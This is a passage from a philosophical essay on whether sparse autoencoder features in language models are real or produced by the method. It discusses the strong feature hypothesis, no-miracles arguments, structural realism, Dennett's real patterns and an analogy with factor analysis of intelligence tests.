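Levins's notion of a sufficient parameter, which Wimsatt takes up, makes the idea of a role more precise. A sufficient parameter is a single quantity that captures the effect of many lower-level differences for a given purpose. In Levins's ecological models, changes over time, a patchy habitat and a poor food supply all affect a species by making its environment uncertain, so uncertainty can stand in for all three. A latent's activity would be a sufficient parameter for some behavior if activations with different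 neuron values but the same latent activity produced the same behavior. Researchers could test this by holding the latent fixed and varying the rest of the activation within its normal range. A latent that passed would be more than a label for a pattern of neurons, because many different patterns with the same latent activity would produce the same behavior.

A feature's causal role identifies it only loosely. Méloux and colleagues found the same role in several places in one small network, so a role need not belong to a single part. In Gemma, the latent for "short" plays part of the causal role of a different latent, the one for "starts with S".

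Researchers cannot use the property that identifies a feature as evidence for that feature too. For example, if they treat two latents as the same feature because the latents have the same effect, that shared effect is not further evidence. Li's output test comes close to this problem because directions and activity alone nearly always predicted its result. The same caution applies to Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary, whose latents correspond across models because training made them correspond. A fairer procedure would be to train separate SAEs, match latents between models by their activity on one collection of texts, and then check on other texts whether removing the matched latents changes the models' predictions in the same way.

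## Are features discovered, or made by the method?

People can accept all these test results and still disagree about what an SAE does. Realists hold that a trained network has a definite set of features and that an SAE finds them with varying accuracy. Pragmatists hold that an SAE divides activation space in one of many possible ways and that we should judge the division by how useful it is. Other views fall between these.

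### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, a critic of realism who was then working on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the clearest account of it in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some things as directions in activation space from the strong claim that networks do nothing except work with such directions. Many researchers also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. If this assumption and the strong claim are both true, a large enough catalog of features would describe a model completely. Smith calls this the strong feature hypothesis. He was not sure that any individual researcher fully believed it, but he thought some research plans depended on it, such as the plan to list all of a model's features and check that each one is safe.

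The best argument for realism is that it led to a successful prediction. Elhage and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to expect features in superposition, and if they were right, something like an SAE should recover interpretable directions. Researchers later found such directions using SAEs. Smith thinks this was very good science but takes it as evidence for the weak claim only, since finding many features does not show that a network contains nothing else.

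He argues that networks may also contain tacit representations, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents a rule tacitly if it behaves according to the rule although nothing inside it stands for the rule. For example, a chess program could move its knights correctly by looking up a stored rule, but it would then need a way to apply that rule. If this always required another stored rule, the chain would never end, so at some point the program must act correctly without looking up a rule. Similarly, DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search through possible positions favored it, and there may be no variable inside the program that stands for the reason.

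This argument shows that some of a network's knowledge must be tacit, but not how much. A realist can reply that most of a network's computation uses features and that only the small steps between them are tacit. AlphaZero is also an imperfect analogy for language models, because it searches explicitly, and Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

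Smith's other objections concern meaning. A network might use a direction to count how many times it has repeated some internal step. This direction would be a real variable, but we could not interpret it by reading the texts that activate it. A latent's role can also vary. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that, in one circuit, seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested narrower roles. These cases count against labels meant to hold everywhere, but they are compatible with the view that networks compute with directions.

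Smith also reasons that if a network has a fixed set of features, as it would under the strong hypothesis, SAEs should converge on that set once they are wide enough, perhaps with a visible change in the scaling curves at that point. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. The leveling-off in small networks trained on logical tasks has since provided some evidence, though not for language models.

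In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have called it "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He considers another version easier to defend, in which directions are the main format of a network's internal states but need not have meanings people can understand, though he remains skeptical of it too.

### The no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend realism by adapting an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. For example, satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, and the fact that it works is a reason to think relativity is at least roughly right. The same reasoning supports belief in the unseen things that successful theories describe, such as electrons.

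Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice, first for networks and then for explanations of networks. We can set it out in five steps:

1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about data they have not seen.
2. This would be a miracle unless their internal variables roughly matched real structure in the world. So there is a correct account of how each network computes, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call its ur-explanation.
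3. A researcher's explanation of a network successfully predicts its activations at every layer, and these activations carry information that the network uses.
4. This would be a miracle unless the researcher's explanation roughly matched the ur-explanation.
5. So the features in the researcher's explanation are real variables in the network's computation.

The second step goes too far if it means that the network contains a list of separate features. Accurate predictions are good evidence that a network tracks something about the world, but it can do so tacitly, without having a separate feature for each thing it tracks.

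The fourth step depends on how often wrong explanations succeed. Colin Howson objected that Putnam's argument leaves out how rare true theories may be. Suppose 1 percent of candidate explanations are roughly right, and 95 percent of the right ones predict well, as do 5 percent of the wrong ones. Then an explanation that predicts well has only a 16 percent chance of being right. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann answered that we can estimate the share of true theories from how often theories in a field succeed. If half of all explanations predict well, and the 95 and 5 percent rates still hold, then half of all explanations must be right, and one that predicts well has a 95 percent chance of being right.

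Their answer works only if wrong explanations rarely predict well, and SAEs don't meet this condition when they are judged by how well they reconstruct activations. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose directions were held close to random starting points, and these reconstructed activations nearly as well as fully trained SAEs. If 80 percent of wrong explanations predicted well, a successful prediction would raise the probability that an explanation is right only from 50 to 54 percent.

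Reconstruction would also favor neurons over features, because the network's own arithmetic, written out neuron by neuron, predicts every activation perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and reject it because it is neither concise nor illuminating. So they need conciseness as well as predictive success to prefer features to neurons. But they also hold that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts and goals of the person who wants it. Conciseness is therefore a good reason to describe a network with features, but a weaker reason to believe that the network is divided into them.

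They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but this does not follow from predictive success. In the three-dimensional example, the axes and the rotated directions each reconstruct every activation exactly, so the argument would support both equally.

A realist can improve the argument by relying on interventions. If researchers use a latent's label to correctly predict the effect of removing that latent, they have made the kind of new prediction that Putnam's argument requires. But this is evidence that individual latents, such as the one for Arabic script, are real, not that the network has a definite set of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not themselves assume that features are directions. They note that anyone who uses an SAE is committed to the theory that features are sparse and linear, and that a TopK SAE adds the assumption that activations are rarely both small and important.

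### Judging a dictionary by its uses

Paulo and Belrose drew the pragmatic conclusion from their seed experiments, and Leask and colleagues drew it from dictionaries of different sizes. The best case for it comes from applications where it doesn't matter whether latents are parts of a network. In an example from Peng, Movva and colleagues, researchers want to know why some news headlines attract more readers than others. They train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, select the latents that best predict engagement and label them. One label is "protests or actions of dissent", and another describes questions or instructions about how to do something. Each label suggests a hypothesis about readers, which the researchers can test on new headlines whether or not the embedding model uses the latent.

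Other uses do depend on whether the features are real. Peng, Movva and colleagues also count a study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic as a success. Lindsey's team traced how a language model writes rhyming poetry. They found that latents for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the line that would end with one of them, and concluded that the model plans its rhymes. This conclusion is about the network, so it is true only if those latents correspond to something the network uses. A pragmatist who accepts it therefore accepts some realism about those latents.

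Pragmatism also does not explain why a dictionary is useful, or why training it again with a different seed recovers many of the same latents when the network is trained but few when the network's weights are random. A pragmatist can reasonably answer that activations contain regularities that many decompositions can exploit. But this answer assumes that the regularities are real and leaves open what they are.

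Williams and colleagues offer a more ambitious defense, which follows from their rejection of one true decomposition. If they are right, feature splitting is not a defect, and large and small dictionaries can both be good for different purposes. They connect this to explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models that cut across each other. But some faults matter for every purpose, such as a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short", which would mislead anyone using it to explain how Gemma spells. A pluralist who calls this an error has to accept that a decomposition can get facts about the network wrong.

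Giving up realism causes the most trouble for safety work. Smith distinguishes existence proofs from guarantees. Researchers only need a tool that sometimes works to find an example of a worrying representation, but to guarantee that a model has none, they would need to know that their catalog of features is complete, which requires something like the strong feature hypothesis.

### Some latents are real, or only the subspaces

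A compromise view is that a dictionary contains both real features and accidents of training. The results for GPT-2 suggest this, because most latents returned either in nearly every run or in almost none. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) treats separating the two as a problem of statistical selection. It uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of variables that have the same correlations with each other as the originals but no connection of their own to the outcome. The method selects a latent only if it is clearly more strongly related to the outcome than its copy is. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the selected latents. For example, if the limit is 10 percent and the method selects 100 latents, we should expect at most about 10 mistakes.

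Such a procedure can show that a latent carries information about an outcome, but it takes the dictionary as given. A latent that mixes two features, or misses some cases of one, could easily pass. The share of latents that recur across seeds varies so much with the settings that a list of real features based on recurrence would vary too. We might also expect justification to come in degrees, as Eronen describes, with no sharp line between real latents and the rest.

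Another compromise is that the subspaces are real and the researcher or the training run chooses the directions inside them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that features are "underdetermined" as mechanisms, because other decompositions of the same activity are possible. They recommend treating the kind of unit that explains a behavior as a hypothesis to test, and they cite Gerasimov and colleagues' subspaces as a case in which the stable organization may lie at a higher level than individual features. Neuroscientists had already found something similar in the prefrontal cortex, where they could still read off the details of a task from a population's activity after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to those details.

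This resembles a position in the philosophy of science called structural realism. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel assumed that light is a vibration in an elastic ether, and from this he derived correct equations for how light is reflected and refracted. There is no such ether, but the equations survive in modern physics. John Worrall concluded in 1989 that a theory's success gives us more reason to believe in the structure it describes than in its entities. Likewise, the relations between activations might be real even if the latents are not.

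Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers a similar view about word meaning, called holism. On this view, a language model captures what "king" means by placing it closer to some words than to others, and two models capture the same meaning to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbors in both. SAE features suggest instead that the meaning of "king" is built from components such as "masculine" and "royal". Grindrod argues that holism survives, provided that the features are countable. Distances between words do not depend on the choice of axes, so rotating all the directions together does not change the facts that holism relies on.

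Later neurons may respond to only some of the directions in a subspace, and distances between activations do not show which ones. This is a problem for both views, and it means researchers have to determine separately for each subspace whether only the subspace is real.

### Features as patterns

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of every item. On this view, a feature could be real without being a thing inside the network. Suppose a picture has 900 dots in black and white stripes, and some dots have the wrong color. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1 percent of the dots are wrong, we can describe the picture with a short rule for the stripes and about 73 bits for the exceptions. If 25 percent are wrong, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so the pattern is still there but using it saves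 few bits. At 50 percent, the rule saves nothing, so there is no pattern.

This criterion excludes an SAE with a separate latent for every activation, which the SAE's own objective allows. Such an SAE could reconstruct the activations perfectly, but its dictionary would be as long as the data, so it would describe no pattern. A GPT-2 dictionary with 16,384 latents contains about 12.6 million numbers, while a billion activations contain 768 billion. That dictionary therefore adds little length, and using it shortens the description if the sparse codes and the remaining errors together are shorter than the activations.

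Dennett also held that two people can see different patterns in the same data and both be right, since one may accept more errors in exchange for a simpler rule. Dictionaries of different sizes could disagree for the same reason, without either being wrong.

The main objection is that the criterion is too easy to satisfy, since an untrained network's activations can also contain real patterns, which belong to the text. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators, uses Dennett's idea of real patterns to describe linguistic structure in both human minds and neural networks. The commentators Nefdt and Ladyman raised a similar issue by asking whether such patterns are in the language or in the head. The reply also expresses doubt that interpretability will clearly show which algorithms are the real ones.

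We could require features to shorten the description of how the network responds to interventions, as well as the description of its activations. A feature that did both would be hard to attribute to the text alone. Dennett's emphasis on prediction suggests a test like this, though his own test was less strict.

### Dictionaries as perspectives

Wimsatt's view of complex systems allows for several decompositions at once. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, he describes simple systems with neat levels, such as atoms, molecules and cells. For more complex systems, such as a fly, we have only perspectives, such as anatomy and genetics, and researchers can solve certain problems within each one. In the most complex cases, which Wimsatt calls causal thickets, so many things affect each other that it is unclear which perspective a problem belongs to. He thought much of psychology and social life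 was like this, with a few orderly regions.

If dictionaries are perspectives, they can differ without contradicting each other, and anything we can find from several of them is robust. This explains why some latents reappear across dictionaries and others don't. It also suggests that a network may have orderly regions, such as the spelling of first letters, where one set of units is clearly better than others, and tangled regions where no set is.

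However, not all dictionaries are good candidates for different perspectives. An anatomist and a geneticist ask different questions, but two SAEs that differ only in their random seed are trained for the same task, so their differences are accidents of training. An SAE and a transcoder are better candidates, because an SAE describes what a layer's activations contain and a transcoder describes what the layer does.

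A perspective should also let us solve some problems using its own variables. Marks and colleagues' readable circuits fell short of this because they accounted for only part of the model's behavior. So a dictionary may be a perspective on some of a network's behaviors but only a rough description of others.

### The comparison with general intelligence

Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether a useful decomposition reveals something real. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, which he attributed to a single general intelligence, now called g. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, explains the correlations between many tests by a few hidden factors. A test's loading on a factor measures how much the factor affects the test. If the factors are uncorrelated, we can compute the correlation between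 two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products.

The table shows two solutions for the same four invented tests.

| Test | Solution A: general ability | Solution A: verbal versus numerical | Solution B: verbal ability | Solution B: numerical ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 0.71 | −0.42 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
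| Geometry | 0.71 | −0.42 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Solution A has a general ability that helps equally on every test, while solution B has two separate abilities. Both give a correlation of 0.68 between vocabulary and reading and, apart from rounding, 0.32 between vocabulary and arithmetic. The correlations match because B is A rotated by 45 degrees, and rotating the factors never changes the fit.

Louis Thurstone, who doubted that there was a single general ability, proposed choosing the rotation in which each test depends on as few factors as possible. This is a preference for sparse loadings, whereas an SAE's penalty favors sparse codes. Measured by the sum of the absolute loadings, solution B is sparser, with 4.0 against about 4.5 for solution A. A psychologist who wants the first factor to explain as much as possible will choose A. Whether general intelligence appears therefore depends on the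 psychologist's preference, not on the test scores.

A factor can fit the data well without corresponding to a single thing. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate in the way Spearman observed without any general ability, if each test draws on a random sample of many small, independent abilities. If two tests each draw on a random half of 1,000 such abilities, they will share about 250 of their 500, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. A latent could similarly summarize many small computations that have no common source.

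Agreement between intelligence tests also does not settle whether they measure something real, because the test makers had partly selected for that agreement, as Wimsatt pointed out. Researchers do not normally select the latents of one SAE to match those of another, so ordinary agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds does not have this problem. The problem can arise when researchers tune their settings for consistency, as Song and colleagues did, and the shared seed in Gemma Scope has a similar effect.

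The comparison with factor analysis also has limits. Standard factor analysis uses only the correlations between tests, which fit every rotation of the factors equally well. An SAE uses the full distribution of the activations, which usually favors particular directions if the network's features are sparse.

The larger difference is that researchers can intervene on every activation of a network. They can push the activations a fixed amount along one direction, leave everything else unchanged, run the same input again and observe every later layer. Psychologists can't do this with a person's general ability. Suppose the four tests were outputs of a network. If a push along the verbal direction changed only one later neuron, while a push along the general direction changed several, solution B would describe units that the network uses separately, although A fits the scores equally well.

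If the later layers read the whole plane evenly, such experiments would not favor either solution. A psychologist could still hope that some hidden fact about the brain would decide between them. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, interpretability researchers already know every weight of the network and can compute every activation exactly, so it is hard to see what further measurement could settle the question.
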